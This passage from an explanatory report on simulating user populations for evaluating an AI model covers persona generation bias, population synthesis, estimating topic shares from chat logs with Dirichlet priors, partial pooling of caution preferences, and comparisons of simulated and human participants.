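share choosing an option ≈ Σ *w*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

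where *d*ⱼ is 1 if agent *j* chose that option and 0 otherwise. The regression penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and it kept 53 of the 300 agents. On questions that it had not used for fitting, the weighted answers were typically off by 9 percentage points. Results varied across 14 Pew surveys, and on the worst two the typical error was about 14 to 16 points.

This method appeals to the agency because it needs only published totals, not individual records. But the totals have to cover questions similar to the new one, and trust in science differs quite a bit from a preference for cautious answers. Because the selection ignores age, the agency could not rely on the ensemble to compare older and younger applicants. The weights may also be negative, in which case they can't represent numbers of people.

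### How generated detail skews opinions

The most common way to enrich a bare persona is to ask a language model to make up the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues tested what this does to simulated opinions. They drew 1,000 people for each US state from census data in which age, sex, race and state are linked, then described them at four levels of detail:

1. Only the census traits, with no model-written content.
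2. Added facts such as income, education and occupation, which a model chose from fixed categories.
3. Added opinions and habits, such as political views, personality and leisure, in the model's own words.
4. A free-form biography that a model wrote from the census traits.

Six open-source models produced about a million personas. The researchers then gave each persona to a language model and asked how that person would vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

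Personas built from census traits alone came closest to the real results. The simulated voters moved to the left as more generated detail was added. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the biographies and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election, while Donald Trump carried 31 in the real one. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training. It appeared too when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them. Changing the prompt to encourage neutrality made little difference.

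The skew also appeared on subjects other than elections. In 20 such questions, more detailed personas were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheap polluting one, the liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There were no human answers to these questions, so we can tell that the detail changes the result but can't tell which version is right. The researchers also compared simulated answers with real ones on 500 Pew questions and found that the effect of persona type varied by topic.

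One possible cause is that the personas' text became more positive as the models wrote more of it. Biographies were full of words like "proud", "love" and "community" and lacked words for hardship. This would be a serious fault in the agency's simulation, since people who apply for help with insurance are often ill, short of money or recently out of work. Cheerful simulated applicants with strong support networks might be satisfied with a direct answer and one caveat when real applicants would want a human adviser.

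Anamnesis appears to contradict this result, since its long generated stories did better than short trait lists. The kind of model may explain the difference. Kang, whose work underlies the platform, argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026) that *base models*, which have only learned to continue text from many writers, preserve a range of voices that later training as an assistant suppresses. Anamnesis's stories come from base models, whereas several of the models that Li, Chen and colleagues used were tuned as assistants. Anamnesis also generates varied people first and then selects those who fit the target, while the biographies in the other study embellish traits that the program has already fixed. Neither study isolates the effects of these differences. A team that wants generated detail should at least run its simulation once without it and see whether the preferred design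 changes.

### Where the population can go wrong

**Empty cells.** Iterative proportional fitting only multiplies, so a zero in the seed stays zero. If the agency's survey had included no older graduates, the fitted table would contain none either, and 70% of younger applicants would have to be graduates, instead of 40%, to match the totals. Some zeros are correct, such as the one for eight-year-olds with doctorates, but others occur only because the sample was small. *Previous Work* describes an early application in which only 609 of the 11,760 cells in a table of six household traits contained anyone. The agency can merge categories or borrow a seed from a larger region. It can also put a small positive number in each doubtful cell, though it will then be simulating people for whom it has no evidence beyond the totals.

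**Intersections with few respondents.** The agency's seed has ten older graduates. If it is a simple random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.27 to 1.63, so older graduates could make up anywhere from 10% to 20% of applicants. The single figure of 15.2% doesn't show this uncertainty. All the variety among older graduates also comes from those ten people, however many copies the program draws.

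Matching many totals at once makes the problem worse, because a few unusual respondents receive very large weights. A standard measure is the *effective sample size*, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. The agency's 100 respondents have an effective sample size of about 84 after fitting. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) reports that in a test on Italian data, the effective sample size was about 1.2% of the actual sample size, or about 12 per 1,000 respondents.

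Many rich sources of personas cover only people who do a particular thing online. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) extracts personas from social media and then selects from them to match a population. More than half of the 599,847 personas that MatrAIx derived from real people come from Wikipedia biographies, and most of the others come from Amazon reviews and a survey of software developers. MatrAIx's designers acknowledge that these sources are not representative. They added synthetic people to make the whole set roughly match world totals for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence.

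Such matching corrects the number of 70-year-olds, but the ones in the data are still those who post reviews. They stand in for 70-year-olds who have never owned a computer and who may well want different things from an assistant. Chat logs miss the same people. The agency needs at least one source that reached people offline. If it has none, it should narrow its claim to applicants who are online.

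MatrAIx includes 63,532 GSS records. A recent round of the survey has about 3,300 respondents, so many of these records must be decades old, and someone who was 30 in 1985 is a poor model for a 30-year-old today. Fitting old records to new totals corrects the proportions but assumes that the associations between traits have not changed. Naszodi argues that this misuses the method, which suits completing a table from a sample of the same population. Deming and Stephan, who introduced the method, warned that it was "not by itself useful for prediction".

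Her example concerns marriages between Americans with different levels of education. Comparing generations with iterative proportional fitting suggests that social cohesion among young adults fell steadily from 1980 to 2010. An alternative method, which preserves a different measure of association, suggests that it rose and then fell, which is consistent with surveys of what people wanted in a partner. The agency faces a similar risk if its seed predates a large expansion of higher education. Even a recent seed may carry this risk if the agency takes the association between age and education from all residents and applies it to applicants, a group already selected by low income or poor health.

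## Estimating what each group would ask about

The agency now has simulated applicants and needs questions for them to ask. It expects questions about eligibility, costs and medical worries, such as whether the plan will pay for a scan a doctor has just ordered.

The mix of topics can decide which design wins an evaluation. Suppose one design earns an average rating of 8 out of 10 on eligibility and costs but only 4 on medical worries, while a rival earns 7 on everything. If medical worries make up a share *m* of the questions, the first design averages 8 − 4*m*, so it wins only if *m* is below 25%. A question set with few medical questions would hide the first design's weakness, however realistic the simulated ratings were.

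Records of what people have asked are a better starting point than questions that a language model invents, because simulated users tend to raise different topics from those real users raise.

### Sources of topic shares

Two public logs contain whole conversations. WildChat comes from a site that gave free access to OpenAI's models to visitors who agreed that their chats could be published. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where people tried different models.

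AI companies have much larger logs but publish only statistics about them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude into topics, and the company now reports on usage regularly in its Economic Index. OpenAI began similar reporting with *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) and continues it in a series of downloadable tables called Signals.

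Other researchers recruit people and record their demographics. The PRISM dataset (Kirk et al., 2024) contains conversations that participants held for the study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid people to share their existing ChatGPT histories.

| Source | Whose prompts | Topic labels | Demographics | Data run to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Visitors who accepted publication | None supplied | Country and state only | July 2025 |
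| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People trying out models | None supplied | None | August 2023 |
| Clio | Holders of free and Pro Claude accounts | Clusters that a model finds and names | None, but language is known | 2024 |
| Economic Index | Claude users, including some businesses | Clusters and fixed labels | A linked survey of about 9,700 users | June 2026 |
| OpenAI's study and Signals | Adults with personal ChatGPT accounts | 24 fixed labels in 7 broad topics | Self-reported age, and gender guessed from first names | September 2026 |
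| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | Clusters | Detailed and self-reported | 2023 |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 paid donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | OpenAI's labels and clusters | Self-reported age and gender | February 2026 |

Newer or larger datasets are not always more useful. The latest WildChat release has 3.2 million nontoxic conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its later traffic and used only conversations from before September 2024. Many WildChat prompts are also near-copies. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered out repeated queries, which reduced about 1.02 million English conversations to 248,000. A team that skips this step may measure how often someone ran a script rather than how often people ask about a topic. The still larger *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde,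 2025) adds answers from more than 50 other models to existing WildChat prompts, so it provides no new data on what people ask.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has no dates or user identifiers (*RAW*, 2026), so a hundred similar prompts could have come from a hundred people or from one. PRISM records who wrote each prompt, but participants were asked to devote some conversations to their values or to controversial subjects, so its topic shares partly reflect those instructions.

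### How labelling changes the shares

Topic shares also depend on who drew up the topics. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and had a language model assign each message one of 24 fixed labels. The model could also see up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" is unclear without context.

Clio draws its topics from the conversations instead of using a fixed list. A model summarises each conversation, and the program converts the summaries into lists of numbers so that similar summaries lie close together. The program groups nearby summaries, and a model names each group and arranges the groups into broader ones. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, this process put 94% in the right category. For privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, so it could miss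 a rare but serious medical worry.

Fixed labels make it easy to compare months and countries but can hide the subject that matters. OpenAI's scheme puts health under "Practical Guidance", with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied both fixed labels and clustering to the same conversations, and the clusters showed that health and wellness was a common theme in India and Brazil. In an earlier draft, they put its share at 8.0% in India and 9.2% in Brazil.

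Estimates of programming's share of a single dataset can differ more than twofold. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) found code in 18.4% of WildChat conversations. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports that Washington Post journalists categorised only 7% of 458 queries from an earlier release as coding. Part of the gap may come from the categories, since a student's programming exercise contains code but can also count as homework help, which made up 18% of the journalists' sample.

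People also disagree about which label fits a conversation. OpenAI checked its labels on 149 WildChat conversations, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's review of the study. Human labellers agreed on the topic with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

None of the public schemes separates eligibility from costs, so the agency has to label the prompts itself. An applicant who asks whether a second job would end coverage for her insulin raises all three topics. The agency needs a rule for such cases, and two people should label the same sample to check that they apply it the same way.

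### What is known about age and gender

In Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages from users who gave their age. About 23% of messages from users under 26 concerned work. This share rose with age, except among users aged 66 or over, for whom it was 16%. People with typically feminine first names sent relatively more messages about writing and practical guidance, while people with typically masculine names more often asked for technical help, information or images. In the draft by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, younger users concentrated on education and programming, while older users asked more about finance, careers and civic matters.

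The most recent figures by age are in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026. The downloadable tables give the share of each topic's messages that came from each age group. The agency needs the reverse, the share of each age group's messages that concerned each topic. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(topic | age) = P(age | topic) × P(topic) / P(age)

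Suppose a topic accounts for 30% of all messages, and people over 55 send 10% of all messages but 12% of those on this topic. The topic then accounts for 0.12 × 0.30 / 0.10, or 36%, of the messages from people over 55. The results for all topics may not add up to 100%, because OpenAI rounds the figures and adds random noise to protect privacy, so the agency should rescale them.

Even after this conversion, the figures are only a rough guide for the agency. OpenAI's age bands split at 45 and 55, while the agency divides its applicants at 50. The topics are also too broad. If younger people ask for tutoring and older people ask about their blood pressure, the two groups can have the same share of "Practical Guidance" even though they ask almost entirely different questions.

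Datasets with individual prompts let the agency apply its own labels, but they include few older people. Of the 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), four were 65 or older. In the four-country dataset, 261 of the 1,252 donors were over 35. The agency's country also may not resemble any of those four. After selecting only questions about health insurance, the agency might have a few dozen prompts per age group.

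### Combining a large log with a small sample

Suppose the agency labels the health insurance questions in a large log. Half are about eligibility, 30% are about costs and 20% are about medical worries, but the log doesn't show who asked them. A smaller dataset with demographics has 30 relevant prompts from people aged 50 or over and 30 from younger people. With only the log, the agency would have to assume that both groups ask about the same things, but with only the small dataset, a few unusual prompts could shift the result.

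A *Dirichlet prior* is a compromise. The Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. The prior works like a set of imaginary prompts that the agency counts along with the real ones. The agency chooses a weight of 20 imaginary prompts and divides them according to the log's shares, which gives 10, 6 and 4. It then adds the real prompts to these counts and divides each count by the total.

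| | Eligibility | Costs | Medical worries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary prompts | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Real prompts, 50 or over | 9 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Estimated shares, 50 or over | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Real prompts, 18 to 49 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| Estimated shares, 18 to 49 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1 |

In general, the estimated share of a topic is

(*wb* + *n*) / (*w* + *N*)

where *w* is the weight, *b* the topic's share in the log, *n* the group's real prompts on that topic and *N* all the group's real prompts. This is a weighted average in which the log counts for *w*/(*w* + *N*), here 40%, and the group's own prompts for the rest. Half of the older people's prompts were medical, and the log pulls that share down to 0.38. The prior also prevents false zeros. If none of the 30 younger people's prompts had been medical, the estimate would still be 4/50, or 0.08.

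With a weight of 100, the imaginary prompts become 50, 30 and 20, and the log gets 77% of the weight. The shares are then 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 for older applicants and 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18 for younger applicants, so the groups now look much more alike.

This can change which design wins. With a weight of 20 and equal numbers of older and younger applicants, medical worries have an average share of 0.26, and the design that is weak on medical questions averages 6.96, just below its rival's 7. With a weight of 100, the average share is 0.22, and the design that is weak on medical questions wins with 7.11.

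The weight therefore needs a justification, and the size of the log doesn't provide one. A million prompts pin down the log's own shares very precisely but don't show how far older applicants depart from them. If the agency set *w* to a million, its 30 real prompts would have no visible effect. The weight expresses how much the agency expects groups to differ. Under a Dirichlet prior, a group's share of a topic has a standard deviation around *b* of

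√(*b*(1 − *b*) / (*w* + 1))

For medical worries, this is about 9 percentage points with a weight of 20 and 4 points with a weight of 100. Since health changes a lot with age, the agency has some reason to prefer the lower weight. A team with data on many groups could estimate the weight from how much those groups differ.

The estimates are also still uncertain. With a weight of 20, a 95% interval for medical worries among older applicants runs from about 0.25 to 0.52. The agency should carry this uncertainty into the results by repeating the simulation many times, each time drawing a new set of shares from the updated Dirichlet distribution.

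Even that interval assumes that the 30 prompts are independent, which they aren't if six people wrote them all. *RAW* reports that 76% of one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 came from repeat users, and that allowing for this made the standard error more than six times larger. Taking one prompt per person is safer, even if the sample shrinks.

### How often a group asks

The agency's estimand *θ* gives the two age groups equal weight but leaves open whether to average over applicants or over questions. If each applicant counts once, the agency needs only the topic shares within each group. If each question counts once, it also needs to know how many questions each group would send, which is

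number of people × share who would use the assistant × questions per user

Suppose 60% of younger applicants would use the assistant and ask six questions each, while 30% of older applicants would use it and ask four. With equal numbers of applicants, younger people would send three quarters of the questions. Medical worries would then make up 0.75 × 0.14 + 0.25 × 0.38, or 20%, of questions instead of 26%. Averaging over questions instead of applicants would change the winner to the design that is weak on medical questions.

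Usage logs can provide the number of questions per user, but only a survey of the whole population can show how many people don't use chatbots at all. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, 189 of them by telephone. Its cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, was 3%. Such a survey measures chatbot use in general, so the agency would still have to guess how many applicants would use its own chatbot.

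Keeping the two quantities apart also prevents a misreading of trends. OpenAI reports in *From asking to doing* (2026) that people over 35 now send a larger share of messages in almost every country, with increases of more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. If older people ask more about health, this shift will raise a country's share of health questions even if nobody's interests have changed. Other trends reflect changes in what people ask. The share of ChatGPT messages about work fell from 47% to 27% in the year to June 2025, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute mainly to changes among existing users.

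### When logs are a poor guide

The people in public logs mostly chose to be there. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat has more power users than a random sample of Microsoft Copilot users. In their draft, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that WildChat overstated programming by a factor of four to seven compared with their own donors, who were themselves people doing paid tasks online.

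Donors differ from other users too. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares the 237 users of the companion chatbot Character.AI who agreed to donate their chat histories with those who did not. It reports that long-standing users, single people and people who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely to. The Dirichlet calculation cannot correct this kind of bias, because it treats the older people's 30 prompts as a random sample from older applicants. Collecting 300 prompts from the same sort of donor would make the agency more confident in the wrong shares.

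A general chatbot may also attract different questions from a specialised one. Someone might ask ChatGPT what happens if they don't report a second job, but is unlikely to ask a chatbot run by the agency that pays for their insurance. Experience also affects what people ask. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as at the start. All the agency's users will be new on launch day. If the agency is allowed to use its helpline records, they are probably a better source of base shares than any chat log, and they include people who have never used a chatbot.

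Language is another gap. About half of the first WildChat release is in English, and researchers often discard the rest, yet more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in another language. Topics can differ by language; Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elder care. If many applicants speak Spanish, the agency should label Spanish prompts separately and, if there are enough of them, treat Spanish speakers as a group with its own shares.

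Topics also change with the calendar and the news. Anthropic (2026) reports that questions about tax were eight times as common among Claude users on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Medical questions were more common at weekends. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each covered only seven days, so the choice of week could have affected the shares considerably. Applicants will presumably ask about eligibility when enrolment opens and about costs when the first bills arrive. The agency could estimate separate shares for the two periods if its log has dates.

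Finally, people may avoid some subjects when they know someone will read what they write. WildChat's visitors had to accept a notice that their data might be published, and the Character.AI donors could remove sensitive passages before submitting their histories. OpenAI's study left out deleted conversations and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. Someone who asks about a sexually transmitted infection and then deletes the chat appears in none of these sources, so the true share of medical worries may be higher than the agency's estimate.

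## Estimating how each group wants the assistant to behave

The agency can now draw an applicant and a topic. It then uses the knob policy to get the level of caution this applicant would like on that topic.

### Writing the policy down

Let *g* be the group, *t* the topic and *k* the setting of the knob. In symbols, the knob policy is the conditional distribution

π(*k* | *g*, *t*)

which gives the probability that a member of group *g* who asks about topic *t* would choose setting *k*. With several knobs, *k* becomes a list of settings, and the distribution must also describe which settings go together. People who want short answers may want fewer caveats too.

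A normal distribution is a reasonable start for a knob that runs from 0 to 100. The agency needs a mean and a standard deviation for each combination of group and topic, which makes twelve numbers for two age groups and three topics. It needs only five if it assumes that age and topic each shift the mean by a fixed amount and that the spread is the same everywhere. This simpler model would miss, for example, older people wanting extra caution only on medical questions. The figures below are averages over topics, to keep the arithmetic short.

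*Steerable Pluralism* by Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) presents a closely related idea. A user's target is a list of desired values between 0 and 1, one for each attribute of a reply. A language model scores the candidate replies on the same attributes, and the program picks the reply nearest to the target. Each target describes one user's wishes, so it corresponds to a single draw from a knob policy.

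### Choosing the knobs

Simulating people's preferences about a setting is only worthwhile if people disagree about it. Adams and colleagues use HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human annotators scored replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity and verbosity would make good settings, but correctness would not, because hardly anyone wants less of it.

The survey in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the dataset of recorded conversations from the previous section, shows which qualities people disagree about. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries how far they agreed that various qualities are important in a language model. Participants answered on a slider that recorded a position from 0 to 100 without showing them the number. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had means of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting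 the participant's own values had a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Participants could also add qualities, and 332 did. Some wanted a model that sounds human, while others wanted one that never pretends to be human. Several asked for short or even blunt replies. Some wanted the model to admit when it doesn't know something, which is close to the agency's knob.

People must also notice the behavior being adjusted. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered the ratings of replies, as did reminders that the model is an AI without opinions, though by less. Longer replies got higher ratings. But these and a few other features of style together explained only 6% of the variation in ratings, so a team that simulates only such features leaves out most of what people react to.

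Finally, a dataset can only reveal preferences about a knob if its replies differ on that knob. PRISM instructed all 21 models to keep their replies to about 50 words, so its ratings can't show who would prefer a full page. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with values. When language models wrote sets of four replies to everyday prompts, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values. Asking one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

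They trained models on both kinds of set, using a language model to choose the replies that best fitted a given value. Models trained on ordinary sets expressed the value hardly more than before, while those trained on the varied sets beat their original versions about 70 to 90% of the time. If the agency collects its own ratings, it should therefore write replies at clearly different levels of caution instead of sampling several from one design.

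### What the main datasets measured

Zhang and colleagues used the varied sets to build Community Alignment, in which people in five countries chose their favourite of four replies. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead asked Americans and Germans to rate replies on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness.

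| | People | Evidence | Limits for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, of whom 7% were 65 or over | Importance of qualities, then ratings of replies from 1 to 100 | English speakers only, short replies |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 choices among replies, 44% with a written reason | Shows the favourite but not by how much |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 in the US and Germany | 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale | Shows how people saw a reply, not what they wanted instead |

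The study by Ali and colleagues gives the clearest figures for differences between groups. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher on the same quality than liberals did. Participants aged 51 to 60 rated replies as 40.6% less helpful than the youngest participants did.

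These percentages sound larger than they are because they come from an ordinal regression, which normally measures effects on the odds of giving a higher rating. If half of the youngest group called a reply helpful, 40.6% lower odds would mean that about 37% of people in their fifties did. All the prompts concerned gender, and according to the extended version of the paper, the replies came from an uncensored model that the researchers sometimes told to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. Older people's dislike of those replies may not carry over to an insurance assistant.

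Differences within groups were large too. People who rated the same reply on the same quality disagreed in 85.3% of cases. Agreement on toxicity within each gender, political and ethnic group the researchers compared was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a measure where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues found the same in a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the five countries. Participants chose among replies that leaned towards opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. In every country, preferences centred on the balanced position, but many people favoured one side or the other.

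In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 models varied by region. One model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and another fell seven places among those from Asia. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, and only slightly more than 100 participants were born in Africa, so part of the regional variation may be chance.

None of these datasets records how much caution people want. The agency can estimate it by labelling the caution of replies in health conversations and looking at how each person judged them. Suppose someone in Community Alignment chose a reply with a caution of 60 over replies at 30, 45 and 80. If only caution mattered to this person, their preferred setting lies between 52.5 and 70, the midpoints between 60 and its neighbours. Ratings can narrow the range further. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that PRISM's scores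 show how strongly a person prefers one reply to another, whereas Community Alignment doesn't record the order of the three rejected replies.

If the agency skipped this work and asked a language model how much caution a 58-year-old would like, the model might well describe a difference between age groups whether or not one exists. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) considers observed judgments stronger evidence than identity labels, partly because they can show that two groups are alike. Richer profiles don't necessarily help. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues reproduce the profile of one PRISM participant, a retired man aged 55 to 64 who wrote about unity and teamwork. That reveals little about how he would like a question on deductibles answered.

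### Partial pooling

Suppose the agency's labelling yields preferred settings for 25 people aged 50 or over and 25 younger people. The older group averages 70 and the younger group averages 50, so the overall mean is 60. Preferences within each group have a standard deviation of 20, so each group's mean has a standard error of 20/√25, or 4 points. Some of the 20-point gap between the groups may therefore be due to chance.

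*Partial pooling* deals with this much as the Dirichlet prior did for topic shares. It pulls each group's mean towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the group is small. The estimate is

*m* + λ(*x* − *m*), where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

Here *m* is the overall mean, *x* the group's observed mean, *n* the number of people in the group, σ the spread within groups and τ the spread of the true group means. The agency takes τ to be 4. Then τ² is 16 and σ²/*n* is 400/25, also 16, so λ is one half. The estimate is 65 for older applicants and 55 for younger ones. The estimate for older applicants would have been 61.7 with five older respondents and 69.4 with 400.

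The overall mean counts as σ²/τ² imaginary respondents, here 25, alongside the 25 real ones in each group.

Two groups don't provide enough evidence to set τ. With many groups of similar size, a team can estimate τ² by calculating the variance of the observed group means, which is roughly τ² + σ²/*n*, and subtracting σ²/*n*, the part due to chance. The agency could do this across groups defined by age, education and region. Its own two groups are 20 points apart, which is more than we would expect if τ were 4. If τ were 10, the estimates would be 68.6 and 51.4.

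With a τ of 4, only about 4% (16/416) of the variance in preferences lies between groups, and the rest is disagreement among people in the same group. Even if the true means are 65 and 55, a randomly chosen older applicant would want more caution than a randomly chosen younger one only 64% of the time.

Pooling misrepresents small groups that really are different. If five applicants awaiting transplants averaged 90, the formula would give 65, and the simulation would treat them much like everyone else. It is right to give little weight to an average from five people, but a wrong estimate may harm this group more than others. The agency could pool them with other seriously ill applicants instead of with the whole population, or recruit more of them.

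### What flattening costs

Giving every simulated older applicant the group's mean preference of 65 is complete *flattening*, because it removes all differences between members of the group. Design A, with a caution of 80, is then 15 points from each applicant's preference, and design B, at 40, is 25 points away, so A is closer by 10 points.

Real applicants vary around 65. If their preferences are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected distance to a design that lies *d* points from the mean is

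σ√(2/π) × e^(−*d*²/2σ²) + *d* × (2Φ(*d*/σ) − 1)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ at 20, the expected distance is about 20.2 for A and 27.0 for B, so A's lead is only 6.8. The flattened simulation makes both designs look better than they are and exaggerates A's lead by nearly half.

The lead shrinks because there is a limit to how much any one person can favour a design. Someone who wants a caution of 80 is 40 points closer to A than to B. Someone who wants 95 is also 40 points closer to A, since both distances grow together. The same limit applies on B's side to anyone who wants 40 or less. The mean of 65 is nearer to 80 than to 40, so more older applicants reach the limit on A's side, and their stronger wishes for caution add nothing to A's lead. (For the same reason, it makes no difference to the lead if the program cuts off draws above 100.)

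Flattening also hides the roughly 40% of older applicants who prefer a caution level below 60 and would therefore rate B higher. In the flattened simulation, no older applicant does.

For younger applicants, the numbers are reversed and B leads by 6.8. If both groups react equally strongly to a bad setting, the leads cancel and the designs tie, so the agency's choice depends on which group reacts more strongly.

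### Sampling from human profiles

Language models tend to flatten differences in people's views even without being told a group average. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models judged 1,618 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum, and sorted their reasons into 60 values, such as autonomy and honesty. The ten values that models used most made up 81.6% of all the mentions of values in their reasons, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values.

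The researchers' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, draws values from human data before the model answers:

1. Count how often people mention each value across all dilemmas.
2. For each topic, estimate a separate distribution of values with a Dirichlet prior centred on the overall one. Its weight of 10 plays the same role as the agency's 20 imaginary prompts.
3. For each simulated answer, draw a profile, such as three values with their relative importance.
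4. Give the model the profile and the dilemma, and ask for a judgment.

The simulated share of people who found an action acceptable differed from the actual share by 8 percentage points on average. The best alternative, a mixture of different models, was off by 22 points, and personas with an age and gender did worse. The improvement was largest on the dilemmas that divided people most, where the gap fell from 31 points to 5. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. All the data come from one English-language forum, so these results don't show whether the profiles would work for people who never post there.

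The agency can use the same procedure. For a 58-year-old applicant, the program would draw a preferred level of caution from the older group's distribution and describe it in words in the persona, instead of giving the language model only the applicant's age. One 58-year-old might get 48 and another 83. The group's mean of 65 is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 under the pooling assumptions, so the agency should redraw the mean in every repetition, along with the topic shares.

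### Stated and revealed preferences

A *stated* preference is what people say they want, and a *revealed* preference is what their choices imply. PRISM allows a rough comparison of the two. Participants first rated the importance of several qualities in a survey, then rated after each conversation how much each quality had influenced their choice of model. The correlations between the two ratings were low, ranging from 0.15 for factuality to 0.30 for safety.

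Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or may want to give a respectable answer. The replies may all have fallen short of their standards, or the conversation may never have raised the issue, as when someone who cares about safety asks only for recipes. Nearly everyone also rated factuality close to the top, which leaves little variation to correlate. The later ratings are still people's own accounts of their choices, so they don't fully show what drove those choices either.

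Choices are a better guide than stated views to how applicants would rate an answer on the day. But an applicant who likes a confident answer in the moment may still have good reason to say that an insurance assistant should be careful. If the two kinds of evidence give different means, the agency should run the simulation with both.

Some answers may reflect no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot. People also interpret the same question differently. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. In tests on two datasets, one of them PRISM, removing the least consistent raters shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale and changed the majority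 verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The 13.2-point shift is larger than the 10-point difference between the agency's age groups.

Inconsistent answers also inflate the spread. If the same people gave their preferred caution twice and their answers correlated at 0.7, only about 70% of the variance would reflect lasting differences between them. The standard deviation would then be 16.7 instead of 20, and A's lead among older applicants would be 7.6 points instead of 6.8. A team that treats all variation as disagreement between people can therefore overcorrect for flattening.

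### A simulated writing study repeated with people

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested whether simulated preferences lead to the same conclusion as real ones. They wanted to know whether an AI system could learn a person's writing preferences from their edits. The system summarised a Wikipedia article, the participant revised the summary for a particular audience, and the system wrote the next one. One version of the system ignored the edits, another saw up to five earlier summaries with their revisions, and a third kept a written list of the preferences it had inferred.

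In the simulation, GPT-4o played both the system and the participant, revising summaries of 20 articles for each of four audiences, including young children watching television and busy managers. After a single edit, both versions that learned from edits produced summaries that needed less revision than those from the version without learning, but they improved no further. The managers were an exception, because GPT-4o already judged its ordinary summaries suitable for them.

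Gröner and Chiou then recruited people to revise ten summaries each, for either children or managers. Of the 64 who finished, they excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. With the remaining 30, the system that saw earlier revisions did not improve significantly. The system that kept a list did, but only eight people had used it, and all of them seemed only to have cut sentences. It also loaded slowly, which may have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou therefore discounted the improvement and concluded that learning from edits was not worthwhile, the opposite of what the simulation suggested.

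GPT-4o's edits differed from people's. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), while people's averaged 88. GPT-4o's were also easier to read by a standard formula and used a less varied vocabulary. Its style was more extreme and more consistent, which made its preferences easy to learn. It also rewrote summaries that already suited the audience, unless the researchers first asked it whether a revision was needed.

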